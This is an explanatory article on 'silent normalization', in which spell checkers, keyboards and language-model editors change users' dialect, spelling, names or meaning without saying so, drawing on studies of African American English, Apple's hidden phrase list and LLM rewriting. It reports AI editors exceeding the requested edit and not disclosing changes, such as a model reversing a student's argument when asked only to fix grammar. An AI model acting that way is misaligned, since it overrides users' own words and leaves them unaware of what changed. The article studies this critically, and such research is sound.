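# Silent Normalization of User Requests by AI Tools

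## What silent normalization is

Silent normalization happens when an AI tool, without telling the user, changes some feature of their text or request to a form that the tool's developer prefers or that training made the default. For example, a British student asks for help with the commas in a paragraph containing "colour" and "organise", and gets back "color" and "organize". Or someone types a description for an image generator, and a second program rewrites it before the generator receives it. Spelling checkers, translation and transcription services, coding tools and chat assistants can make similar changes. Many of these tools now run on large language models, which are trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues.

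Most such changes are small, and many are improvements. They matter because users cannot accept or reject a change they do not know about, and because a widely used tool makes the same change to many people's words.

### Three conditions

Silent normalization occurs when an AI tool's output replaces a definite feature of the user's request with a preferred or default form, without telling the user. The feature might be a spelling, a verb tense or a named model.

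The first condition excludes defaults that only fill a gap. Someone who asks for a short email to a landlord and gets American spelling has lost nothing, because the tool had to choose some spelling. But a feature can be definite without an explicit instruction. A writer who submits a paragraph for editing has already chosen its words, whether or not she types "keep my wording". When someone asks a chatbot a question, however, writing "colour" is only weak evidence that they want British spelling in the answer.

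The second condition is that the change must be toward some standard. A plain error also departs from the request, but in no particular direction. One output is rarely enough to tell the two apart, but the difference is obvious over a thousand outputs, because a merely careless tool would change "color" to "colour" about as often as the reverse. The condition can be met even if nobody at the company intended the result.

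A tool gives notice only if it shows the user what it changed. A sentence in the terms of service about editing for clarity does not do that, and neither does a heading such as "Here is your improved version". If the user has to compare the two texts line by line to find the change, the tool has not disclosed it.

| Outcome | What happens to the requested feature | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
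| Silent normalization | A preferred or default form replaces it | Nothing |
| Disclosed change | A preferred or default form replaces it | What changed |
| Open refusal | The tool declines that part of the request | That the tool declined |
| Plain error | Something wrong replaces it, with no lean toward a standard | Nothing |
| Requested correction | A standard form replaces it at the user's request | The user already expects the change |

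Permission to fix typing mistakes does not extend to grammar that was already right for its writer and purpose. Changing such grammar is over-correction, and doing it without telling the user is silent normalization, even though the user asked for some editing. Partial compliance is a related outcome in which the tool gives a vaguer or weaker answer than the user requested and does not say that it held anything back.

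### A worked example: "She been finished it"

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many, though not all, African Americans speak. Its grammar includes a stressed "been", which linguists write as BIN, that places an event in the distant past. *African American English*, a chapter in the online Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures (APiCS), translates "Sue BIN sung" as "Sue sang a long time ago". So "She been finished it", with "been" stressed, means that she finished it long ago.

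Suppose a character in a novel asks whether a colleague has only just finished a report, and another character replies, "She been finished it." The novelist asks an AI editor to fix the typos, and it returns "She has finished it." The new sentence is standard English, but it no longer answers the question, because it would also be true of a report completed five minutes ago. It is closer to an AAE sentence with an unstressed "done", such as "Sue dən sung that song", for which APiCS gives the meaning "Sue has already sung that song". An edit that kept the novelist's meaning would read "She finished it a long time ago."

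Writing does not show stress, but the editor could have recognized the stressed "been" in the novelist's sentence from its grammar. *Investigation of the Effect of Contextual Factors on BIN Production in AAE* (Neal, Whitmal and colleagues, 2020) treats "been" before a past verb form, as in "Bruce BIN ran", as a setting that requires the stressed marker. In the study, nine speakers from a small town in southwest Louisiana listened to short contexts and then read sentences aloud, always with the spelling "been". With one participant excluded for not meeting the task criteria, a listener familiar with the variety heard BIN in 85% of the readings where the context called for it and in 46% of those where it did not. As the second figure suggests, written "been" is ambiguous in many other sentences, and a good editor might have to ask the writer.

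The construction is also familiar to people who work on language software. *VALUE* (2022), a set of rules for turning standard English into AAE for testing, changes "He ate a long time ago" to "He been ate". The annotation guide in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) lists "They been left" among the features to look for. Both rely on the linguist Lisa Green's 2002 description of AAE.

In a silent edit, the novelist gets her page back with "She has finished it" in place and perhaps a line saying that the typos are gone. Unless she rereads the dialogue, the change goes into the book. A disclosed edit could contain exactly the same words, with a note that "been finished" became "has finished". The edit is no better, but she knows what the character meant and can restore it. In an open refusal, the editor returns the sentence unchanged with a message that it edits only into standard American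 English, so she gets less help but keeps her meaning. Refusals are more familiar from requests that break a company's safety rules, but a tool can decline an edit in the same way. A plain error such as "She has been finished" reads so badly that she would probably catch it, while "She has finished it" is harder to spot because it reads well.

### Dialect, register and the standard variety

A dialect is a variety of a language tied to a region or social group. It has its own vocabulary and grammar, and linguists do not treat it as a failed attempt at the standard. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) traces the recognition of AAE as rule-governed to William Labov's work of 1972. In the AAE sentence "he be walking to school", "be" marks a habit, so a tool that substitutes "he is walking to school" changes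 a statement about his routine into one about what he is doing now.

Register is the level of formality and manner of speaking suited to a situation. The same person may text a friend "can't make it, sorry" and write to a judge that she regrets being unable to attend. A tool can preserve a text's dialect and still normalize its register, for example by turning a blunt complaint into a courteous one. But dialect and register often change together. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) reports that about 300,000 people in the Italian province of South Tyrol speak mainly German dialects in everyday life and also use them in informal writing. An assistant that changes a message from one of these dialects into standard German will usually make it sound more formal.

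The standard variety of a language is the form taught in schools and used in official writing. Platzgummer and colleagues list the features that earlier scholars identified: it is used across regions, people regard it as the best form, reference works codify it, and institutions enforce it. None of these features concerns how well it conveys meaning.

Standard language ideology is the belief that one variety of a language is the correct one. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, call this belief common and false. They argue that no real community speaks the standard, which is an abstraction defined by contrast with the speech of marginalized groups. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, uses an older name for the belief, the "myth of the standard language". The belief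 is relevant to the silence as well as the normalization, because anyone who thinks "has finished" is simply the right way to write "been finished" will see the change as a correction, and software seldom reports each correction.

Language models tend to favor standard English even when nobody requests an edit. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a test in which six models received the opening of a real tweet in AAE and two possible continuations, one in AAE and one in standard English. All six assigned a higher probability to the standard English continuation. The results were more mixed when the models answered a multiple-choice question instead. Microsoft's Phi-4 picked the standard version 60% of the time, Google's Gemma-3 picked the AAE version 63% of the time, and a DeepSeek model split about evenly. Despite the paper's title, this experiment measured how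 models continue text, not how they correct it. The tendency it found would be expected to produce silent normalization in an editing tool, but studies of editing have to test that directly.

Unfamiliarity with the dialect is probably not the whole explanation. De Timmerman and colleagues gave models excerpts from recorded conversations. With its reasoning mode on, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, was the best of those tested at detecting five AAE features, scoring 0.91 out of 1. In the same mode, it also used the least AAE when continuing the conversations.

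### Chosen and inherited standards

The preferred form can come from a chosen standard or an inherited one. The developer sets a chosen standard on purpose, through a word list, a policy or a hidden instruction. The system picks up an inherited standard from its training data or from the preferences of the people who rated its answers.

American spelling illustrates both. Somebody chose to offer "English (US)" as a primary language setting in ChatGPT and Claude. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, found the same preference in training data. They compiled 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms and counted them in six pretraining corpora, the large text collections from which models first learn, and in 21 post-training datasets, which developers use afterwards to shape a model into an assistant. American forms were more common in all 27, and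 made up 76% of nearly 29 million occurrences in the post-training data. Models wrote American English by default, and an explicit request for British English reduced this tendency but did not reliably remove it. That last result comes closest to the definition above, because the user has requested a definite feature.

Raters' preferences are a second way that assistants can inherit a bias toward mainstream English, though the evidence for it is more mixed. Developers often train a reward model on people's judgments of which answer is better, then use its scores to train the assistant. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on paired texts in mainstream English and African American English (AAE). When software had produced the AAE versions, all 17 models scored the mainstream English text higher. When people had written both versions, only six did,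 while nine scored the AAE text higher and two showed no clear difference. The first result may therefore partly reflect stilted machine translation. The human-written test also has a weakness, because the researchers had to score those texts without the prompt that a reward model normally receives.

An output alone seldom shows which kind of standard produced it. The spelling "color" looks the same whether it came from a menu setting, a hidden instruction or web pages in the training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of how one habit arose. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. The company traced the increase to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI had meant the signal to reward playfulness,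 but it also produced the goblin habit, which then spread to answers outside that personality. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, the company added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins. This was not silent normalization, because it did not change any user's own wording, but it shows how a company can add a chosen standard on top of an inherited one. OpenAI found the cause by comparing outputs from inside training, which outsiders do not have.

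Outsiders who guess the cause of a tool's behavior from its output can be badly wrong. In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern argued in *The Guardian* that ChatGPT overused "delve" because workers in Africa, where the word is common in business English, had helped to train it. Ugwuanyi checked a large corpus of online news and found that "delve into" was most frequent in several Asian Englishes, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not among the leaders. This removes much of the reason to believe Hern's explanation, though it doesn't disprove it, because news writing differs from business writing.

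The distinction matters because a developer can withdraw or announce a hidden instruction in an afternoon, while changing an inherited preference may require different data or further training. The developer also may not know that the preference exists.

### Who decides and who knows

Some normalization is welcome. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black Americans and found that they tended to prefer mainstream English as the default in formal settings, were more interested in AAE in informal ones, and wanted to make that choice themselves. Kelly Webb-Davies, in *The Tower of B[A.I.]bel is a Flawed Building*, who has taught academic English to international students, defends writers who use AI to reach a standard that universities and employers will judge them by. She argues from experience rather than measurement, but she identifies a real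 problem: when writers are advised to keep their own voice, they bear the penalty for following that advice.

Asking tools to reproduce whatever dialect a user writes in would therefore be too simple. Smith and colleagues point out that a chatbot which imitates its users' dialect risks stereotyping or appropriating it, while one that always answers in the standard dialect reinforces the old hierarchy. They see no behaviour that is right in every setting. The dilemma is hardest when a tool writes in its own voice, because a tool editing the user's words can leave them unchanged or ask before changing them.

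The same edit can therefore be a service to one person and a loss to another, depending on who decides on it and who knows about it. If the novelist asks for standard English, she both decides and knows. If the company has set a rule and the tool reports each change, the company decides, but she can overrule it. If the instruction is hidden, only the company knows. If the standard is inherited, nobody may have decided on it, and the company may learn of the pattern only when somebody counts the edits.

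## How spelling and grammar checkers decide what counts as an error

A spelling checker has only the typed letters and the surrounding text, so it has to estimate whether the writer meant to type those letters. The simplest checkers compare each word with a stored list and flag any word that isn't on it. To suggest a correction, a checker must also rank the alternatives. The classic way to do this is the noisy-channel method, which Kernighan, Church and Gale applied to spelling at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1990. It treats a typed word as a possibly garbled copy of the word the writer intended.

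### The noisy-channel method

Suppose someone types the word w. The checker lists candidates, meaning words the writer might have intended. These include w itself and words that differ from it by a few letters. For each candidate c, the checker needs two numbers. P(c) is the probability of the word before anyone considers the typing, which developers usually estimate by counting words in a large collection of text. P(w|c) is the chance that a person who intended c would type w, which depends on such things as which keys are neighbours and which letters people tend to double or drop. The checker then chooses the candidate c that maximizes

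P(c) × P(w|c)

Under Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer meant c, given that they typed w, is P(c) × P(w|c) / P(w). P(w) is the same for every candidate, so dividing by it doesn't change the ranking.

A checker might encounter "finna", an AAE word that means "about to". The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose "finally" is the only other candidate and makes up one word in 10,000 of the training text, so P(finally) = 0.0001. A person who means "finally" would very rarely type "finna" by mistake, so let P(finna|finally) also be 0.0001. A person who means "finna" nearly always types it correctly, so let P(finna|finna) = 0.95. The remaining value, P(finna), depends on whose writing the developer collected.

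| | More AAE in the training text | Less AAE in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| P(finna) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Score for "finna" | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Score for "finally" | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Result | Keeps "finna" (about 90% probability) | Prefers "finally" (about 91% probability) |

The two columns use the same keystrokes and the same model of typing mistakes, and differ only in the training text. With these numbers, the result changes at a word frequency of about one in 95 million, and a writer cannot know which side of that threshold a word falls on. This is the simplest form of an inherited standard, because the training text leads the checker to treat "finna" as an error without anyone having to decide that it is one.

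Newer keyboards also use the neighbouring words to estimate P(c), which can help. In "I'm finna leave", "finally" fits badly before "leave". If the context made "finally" 100 times less likely and left "finna" at one in a billion, the checker would keep "finna" with a probability of about 90%. But the estimate for "finna" in that position also comes from training text, and a model trained on few examples of the construction may lower that estimate just as much. This is a realistic concern because the language models in the tweet experiment described earlier favored standard English.

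### Underlining, suggesting and replacing

A checker that prefers "finally" still doesn't have to change anything. hi-tech.ua's *Microsoft has added spell checking and autocorrection to Notepad* (2024) describes the usual options in Notepad, which marks a suspect word in red, offers alternatives when the user right-clicks on it, and automatically replaces minor and obvious misspellings.

An underline leaves the word unchanged, and a suggestion changes it only if the writer accepts the alternative after seeing both versions. Either can annoy or insult her, or persuade her to abandon a word that was right, but she knows what the software flagged. Only automatic replacement can be silent, because it can happen while she is looking at the keyboard or thinking about the next sentence.

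Automatic replacement also calls for more confidence than a suggestion does. At 91% probability, a checker that always replaced "finna" with "finally" would be wrong about one time in eleven, even if its estimates were perfect. That might be good enough for a suggestion, but it is a poor rate for changing messages that people send under their own names. The rate would be worse for anyone who uses "finna" regularly, because the estimate averages over everyone whose writing is in the training text.

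Microsoft Excel automatically converts entries that look like dates into dates, which can corrupt data even though the change is visible. SEPT2, long the symbol for the human gene septin 2, becomes 2-Sep, and MARCH1 becomes 1-Mar. Excel stores each date as a number, so a biologist who notices the problem and changes the cell back to text gets a five-digit number instead of the gene symbol.

Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, searched the supplementary files of 18 journals and found such errors in 704 of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files, or about 20%. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, found them in 3,436 of 11,117 papers, or about 31%. The problem persisted despite publicity, but it may not have grown, because the later search used better software that also caught the five-digit numbers.

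The committee that names human genes changed SEPT1 to SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 to MARCHF1 in its 2020 guidelines, partly because spreadsheets were converting the old names to dates. In 2023, Microsoft added a setting to turn off this conversion. The researchers who published the affected papers were checking their own data, and many had colleagues and reviewers looking at it too, yet the dates still reached print. Such a change can go unnoticed in a table with thousands of rows, even though anyone who looks at the right cell can see it.

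### Names marked as typos

Personal names are hard for a checker because parents keep inventing and importing them, and because a rare name often resembles a common word. A British campaign called I Am Not A Typo checked the names of babies born in England and Wales in 2021 against Microsoft Word's English (UK) dictionary. Creative Moment's *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update English (UK)* reports that the dictionary flagged 5,492 of the 13,532 names given to at least three children, or 41%. It flagged Esmae, a name given to 2,328 girls between 2017 and 2021, but accepted Nigel, which was given to 36 boys in the same period.

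The 41% is a share of names, and a name with three bearers counts as much as Olivia, so the figure overstates how many children the problem affected. Cambrian News reported that the dictionary flagged seven of the 100 most common Welsh girls' names and six of the boys', including Seren and Osian. According to The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect filters* (2024), the campaign tested Irish names such as Oisin and Daithi without their accents, because the official statistics leave accents out. Some families would consider those spellings mistakes.

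Most of these cases involved a visible red underline, but some software replaces the word automatically. In Hyphen's *I’m not a typo, so why does autocorrect keep changing my name?* (2024), a writer with an Asian name describes learning from a colleague that autocorrect was changing it to "Dorito". TechSpot gives other examples, including an iPhone that changed US congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's first name to "paramilitary". In these cases, the person whose name is changed is often not the one typing and may never see the draft.

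The omissions seem to have come more from neglect than from policy. In 2014 Microsoft added names from the fantasy series *Game of Thrones* to its Office dictionary without announcing it. When journalists asked, the company said it kept its spellers up to date with names that appear often in films, books and television, according to Office Watch's *Office ‘gets’ Game of Thrones*. Microsoft was evidently choosing which names to add, and it paid more attention to names on television than to names in birth records.

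Microsoft fixed the problem fairly easily once it used official baby-name data as a guide. About a year after the campaign began, the company added hundreds of names and improved the pattern matching that recognizes likely names outside its list. When the campaign repeated its test on newer data in 2025, it found that 43% of names were flagged, MadTech reported. After the update, it found 2%. These are the campaign's own figures and cover only Microsoft's software, and a name that passes in Word may still be flagged on a phone. Microsoft had also worked with a separate group, Elimin8Hate, on a crowd-sourced list of Asian names. Jayaraman (2024), in *Microsoft's commitment to global inclusion in action*, writes that the speller already recognized three out of four of them and that the company added the rest.

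### Profanity and the iPhone keyboard

For years, iPhones changed a common expletive to "ducking", often when people had typed it correctly. A rule that ranks clean words above vulgar ones would explain this, and a developer who looked inside Apple's software found signs of one. Word frequency can't easily explain it, because the expletive is much more common than "ducking" in casual messages.

Sverre (2026), in *I Dumped Apple's Fucking Word List*, extracted a system dictionary from a Mac and found labels that mark words as vulgar, offensive or sensitive. Some of the labels are strange. "Oedipus" is marked as vulgar, "Tom" and "Mick" as offensive, and "niggle" as sensitive. The same software can count the vulgar words a person uses by app and recipient, so it could learn to allow a word in messages to a friend but avoid it in email to a boss. Sverre inferred from function names in the code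 that the software chooses a clean alternative when the best candidate is a vulgar word the user has not established in that setting. His own database stayed empty even after a test with several swear words, so the details are uncertain.

Apple relaxed the rule in 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes Craig Federighi, the company's software chief, promising that the iOS 17 keyboard would learn the "ducking word" too. The update also introduced a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, to predict words. MacRumors' *iOS 17* found, after a few weeks of use, that autocorrect was less aggressive with slang, acronyms and colloquialisms. According to Sportskeeda, the new keyboard briefly underlines corrected words and shows the original when the user taps one. The correction is therefore disclosed to users who look before the underline fades.

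Apple did not disclose that the iPhone keyboard also excludes certain phrases from its suggestions and swipe typing. In November 2026 the independent researcher Derik Kauffman published Swipeblocked, a website that decodes the hidden list of these phrases. The English list has 4,513 entries in iOS 27.0, up from about 1,700 in 2020, and 27 other languages and scripts have similar lists. *Phrases excluded from iPhone keyboard suggestions and swipe typing* (2026) explains that before the keyboard offers a candidate, it checks the last two to six words, including the candidate, against the list. Apple stores only a short numerical fingerprint of each phrase, so some innocent strings match by coincidence. Kauffman found 176 meaningless strings in the English list, which the keyboard blocks like the rest.

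When the keyboard only leaves a listed phrase out of its suggestions, it replaces nothing, so this is not silent normalization. Swipe typing, in which the user slides a finger across the letters of a word, can replace what the user meant to type. Reuters tried a small sample of the phrases on an iPhone and reported the results in *Apple's predictive text restrictions include political terms*, published by The Jerusalem Post. "United Ireland" often came out as "United Iceland" and "white man" as "white mean", while "red man" and "blue man" caused no difficulty. The keyboard can also change a word already on the screen. In Swipeblocked's demonstration, someone enters "left wing" and then swipes "conspiracy", and "wing" changes to "wrong".

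This doesn't quite fit the definition of silent normalization, because nobody at Apple can have preferred "United Iceland". The preferred form is anything that isn't on the list. Still, these are not plain errors, because a decoder that was merely inaccurate would fail on "blue man" as often as on "white man". Kauffman became suspicious when he noticed a similar difference, with swiping failing on "white man" but working on "black man".

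Apple did not comment on the list. It told Reuters that users can always type specific words and override predictions, and that the keyboard avoids suggestions that might be inappropriate or offensive. Both points are fair, since the list does not affect typing letter by letter and its entries are overwhelmingly vulgar or related to drugs, sex or violence. Turning a sloppy swipe into a slur would do more harm than making people spell the slur out. That argument is weaker for "Tibetan independence" or "Kashmir dispute", though as Swipeblocked cautions, a phrase's presence on the list does not show why Apple put it there.

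Avoiding accidental slurs does not justify keeping a word list secret. A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Reuters that he could see an argument for such a list but that it "should not be secret".

Google took a more open approach in 2022 when it added "assistive writing" to Google Docs, with AI suggestions that included warnings about language that might not be inclusive. Northeastern University's *Google Docs’ AI-powered inclusive writing auto-correct now under fire* reports that the feature was on by default for business customers. It suggested "police officers" for "policemen" and, less sensibly, "property owner" or "proprietor" for "landlord". Google responded to criticism by saying that its language models learn from millions of common phrases and can pick up human biases. That may explain some of the odd suggestions, but Google had also chosen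 to offer advice on inclusive language.

Many users found Google's suggestions irritating or preachy. Because the suggestions were visible, users could object to them, and a landlord who disliked "proprietor" could keep the original word. Google's suggestions drew complaints while the company was still introducing them, whereas Apple's list was at least six years old before the public heard of it. This suggests why a company might be tempted to hide its standards, though one comparison can't prove that open standards attract more criticism than hidden ones.

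### Over-correction by grammar checkers

Errors are harder to define in grammar than in spelling, because a sentence usually has many acceptable forms. Researchers distinguish between minimal edits, which make a sentence grammatical with as few changes as possible, and fluency edits, which make it sound like the work of a skilled native writer. Given "I have many informations about this", a minimal edit produces "I have a lot of information about this." A fluency edit might produce "I know a lot about this", which is smoother but changes the writer's claim from having information to knowing something.

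Which approach is better depends on the user. A job applicant writing in a third language may want her text to be as fluent as possible, while a teacher marking an essay needs to know which errors the student made. A tool over-corrects when it makes fluency edits for someone who asked for minimal ones.

The usual score for grammar checkers penalizes this. It combines two measures. Precision is the share of a tool's edits that are correct, and recall is the share of the real errors that the tool fixes. The general formula, with P for precision and R for recall, is

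Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Setting the F-score's β to 1 weights precision and recall equally. Researchers in grammar correction normally set it to 0.5 to favor precision, because they consider a false correction more harmful than a missed error. A learner may believe the false correction, and a confident writer may stop trusting the tool.

Suppose a text has ten real errors. One checker makes five edits, of which four are right, so its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.4. A second checker makes 20 edits, of which eight are right, so its precision is 0.4 and its recall is 0.8. With β at 1, both have an F-score of 0.53. With β at 0.5, the first scores 0.67 and the second 0.44. The second checker fixes twice as many errors, but it also changes 12 things it should have left alone, compared with one for the first.

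Language models tend to over-correct. An early test, *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), found that ChatGPT was good at detecting errors and wrote very fluent corrections, but often changed more than it needed to. That model is long obsolete, but researchers still distinguish between fluency edits and minimal ones. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) notes that large language models excel at fluency edits and that researchers have done much less to adapt them to minimal ones. Its training schedule, designed for minimal edits, produced the best result yet for a single model on a standard minimal-edit test. Training can therefore make a model edit more sparingly, at least for the kind of text in the test. When an ordinary user asks a chatbot to fix a paragraph,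 the balance between fluency and minimal edits depends on the chatbot's general training, and if it rewrites whole sentences, the changes go well beyond grammar.

The F0.5 score has a more basic weakness for dialect. It counts an edit as correct if the edit matches what human annotators did to the same sentence, and the best-known test sets consist mainly of essays by English learners, which the annotators reasonably brought closer to standard English. If annotators treated the novelist's "She been finished it" the same way, a checker that changed it to "She has finished it" would gain precision, and one that left it alone would lose recall. A high score is therefore evidence that a tool avoids needless changes to learners' essays, but not that it leaves dialect alone. A developer could raise the score for years without learning whether the tool changes dialect.

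### What thirteen Black American users reported

Scores also don't measure how people experience the corrections they get. In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use writing tools. Participants spent three minutes writing gossip in Google Docs as if texting a best friend, and were encouraged to use slang and ignore mistakes. They then discussed how the software had handled their writing. After that, the interviewer pasted the story into ChatGPT and asked for ten more sentences in the same tone and vernacular.

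Many participants valued the tools, mostly for work, where they used them to sound more professional in emails to colleagues and business contacts. One thought that text generators could help people get past automated screening of job applications. She also said that her parents, whose first language is not English, dictate messages to vendors and rely on the underlines to catch words the software has misheard. Another participant described a benefit of Grammarly but objected to what it implied. She said that it helps a person sound "more intelligent", and then added, "like an American person, or like a Caucasian person".

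The complaints were mostly about private messages, where nobody had asked for a professional tone. One woman said autocorrect could turn her slang into nonsense. Another had to undo its changes when she texted friends. A third had tried to train her phone to accept her words, but it kept changing them. She wanted the software to "just let me type how I type". Participants also saw red lines under their own names, and one said the marks made her self-conscious about words she knew were right. Several worried that constant correction teaches people, especially children, that their way of speaking is wrong.

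Some participants wanted tools that could converse in AAE, but better imitation of it would not have satisfied everyone. When ChatGPT continued one woman's story in an imitation of her style, she compared the result to films from the 1970s and called it "almost disrespectful". She suggested separate modes for creative and academic writing, then had second thoughts because an academic mode tied to standard English would still be exclusionary.

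The interviews explain why corrections hurt, but 13 people are too few to show how common these experiences are. The researchers recruited partly through the lead author's social networks, ten of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and none was older than 44. The interviews are also limited as evidence about silent changes, because participants could describe only the corrections they had noticed. Most of what they described was a red line or a word that they had caught and changed back.

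## How language models change the style and meaning of text they edit

A grammar checker usually marks one word or phrase at a time, but a chatbot asked to improve a paragraph returns a new one, normally without listing its changes. Several research teams have compared the original and edited versions of large numbers of texts. They agree that models from different companies shift people's style in similar directions, but disagree about how much the models also change what people meant.

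### Thirteen markers of style

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) measures changes in style using 300 first-person stories from an existing research collection. The stories averaged 244 words and included oral history transcripts, Reddit posts and written recollections. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three different prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while keeping its meaning, another to improve it while keeping the author's voice and emotional tone, and the third simply to rewrite it.

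The study compared the rewrites with the originals on 13 markers, such as word length and the number of commas. Because the markers come in different units, it expressed each change as Cohen's d:

d = (average after rewriting − average before) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the stories normally differ from one another. Commas, for example, rose from about eight to about 13 per story, an increase of 1.4 standard deviations (d = 1.40). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words, van Nuenen instead divided the change by the spread of the individual changes, so an average over all 13 markers is only a rough summary.

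| Marker | Average change | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Dashes | +326% | +1.12 |
| Commas | +67% | +1.40 |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% | +1.59 |
| Emotion words | +14% | +0.58 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31% | −0.48 |

These figures are averages over the three models for the first prompt. Each of the 13 markers moved in the same direction in all three models, but the size of the change varied. The average absolute d was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. A plain request for a rewrite, without the word "improve", gave a similar average across the models (1.16, compared with 1.11 for the first prompt).

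The models' agreement is striking, but van Nuenen chose the markers from earlier research. The models also differed in how they handled sentence breaks. GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged sentences, while Claude split them and added about nine sentences per story.

The changes also seem to move the text toward a standard, which distinguishes normalization from plain error. Contractions fell sharply in the oral histories (d = −1.15) but barely in the written recollections (d = −0.11), which were already more formal. The rewrites also lost much of what had distinguished the stories from one another. Van Nuenen tried to match each rewrite to its original by style alone and succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected by chance. The study didn't include human editors, so it can't show whether a heavy-handed one would have done better.

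### When the user asks to keep their voice

A request for a rewrite invites changes in wording, so a prompt that asks the model to keep the writer's voice is a better test of silent normalization. That prompt reduced the average effect from 1.11 to 0.76, which is still close to the conventional threshold for a large effect.

The prompt protected some features much better than others. Contractions were close to unchanged on average, even though the paper's introduction lists them among the features that the prompt fails to protect. The prompt reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only about 10 to 15%. Edits made with the prompt also still removed words like "because" and added phrases of hindsight such as "looking back", so narrators who had been explaining an experience as it happened began to sound as if they had already made sense of it.

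When asked for the author's voice, the model sometimes invented one. In one story, the narrator notices that a stranger online has changed their username to "disgusting trash", becomes worried and sends a message. The original narrator says only that they like to keep everyone around them happy. Claude's version adds "Something inside me shifted" and describes an almost instinctive need to see other people doing okay. Claude's rewrites were also more similar to each other under the voice prompt than under the first prompt. The other two models' rewrites did not become more alike to a similar degree.

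### Whether the meaning survives

Van Nuenen concluded that the models changed the form of the stories much more than their content. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about student essays. They used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and revised the essay. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's.

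When students edited text, the frequency of nouns, pronouns and other parts of speech typically changed by less than 5%. The models cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and increased adjectives by 40 to 87%, even when the researchers asked for minimal edits.

Some edits changed the argument too. One student argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not yet outweigh the "persistent cons", and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. The researchers asked Claude Haiku to correct only the grammar. Its version begins "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason, but it still concludes that America is not ready, so the argument becomes incoherent. It also drops the "perhaps" and adds that the conclusion holds until the country can introduce the cars efficiently. No grammatical error in the student's sentence required these changes.

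The experts' comments may have encouraged such edits, because they covered content as well as wording. A model told to fix only grammar but also shown a comment about weak evidence receives conflicting requests. But in the general and minimal edits, the emotional tone shifted even more when the models did not see the comments, so the comments are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### What embedding similarity can miss

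Both studies relied on embeddings to measure meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, and gives texts with similar content similar vectors. For two vectors a and b, the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two texts' vectors point in the same direction and is near 0 when the vectors have little in common. In van Nuenen's study, the average similarity between original and rewrite ranged from 0.84 (Gemini) to 0.90 (GPT-5.4), with Claude at 0.85. Random pairs of texts scored 0.22. Abdulhai and colleagues instead plotted the vectors on a two-dimensional map. The students' revisions moved the texts short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them long distances in roughly the same direction.

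Both teams used versions of the same small embedding model, MiniLM-L6-v2, and their results conflict less than their conclusions do. The straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is √(2 − 2 × similarity). A typical Gemini rewrite had a similarity of 0.84 to its original, which gives a distance of 0.57, while random pairs of texts had a similarity of 0.22, which gives 1.25. By this measure, the rewrite was about 45% as far from its original as an unrelated text would be. A score of 0.84 seems close to perfect mainly because random pairs are an easy baseline to beat.

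Embeddings also poorly capture some of the changes that matter most to a writer. The student's sentence and Claude Haiku's version share a subject and most of their ideas, so their vectors could be close even though one reverses the other's reasoning. Conversely, changing casual wording to formal wording can move a vector without altering any claim. Van Nuenen's scores are good evidence that the stories remained recognizably the same, and the map by Abdulhai and colleagues is good evidence that the models made large and similar changes. Neither shows how many writers ended up saying something they didn't mean, which would require checking the claims one at a time.

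### Neutral essays and stronger opinions

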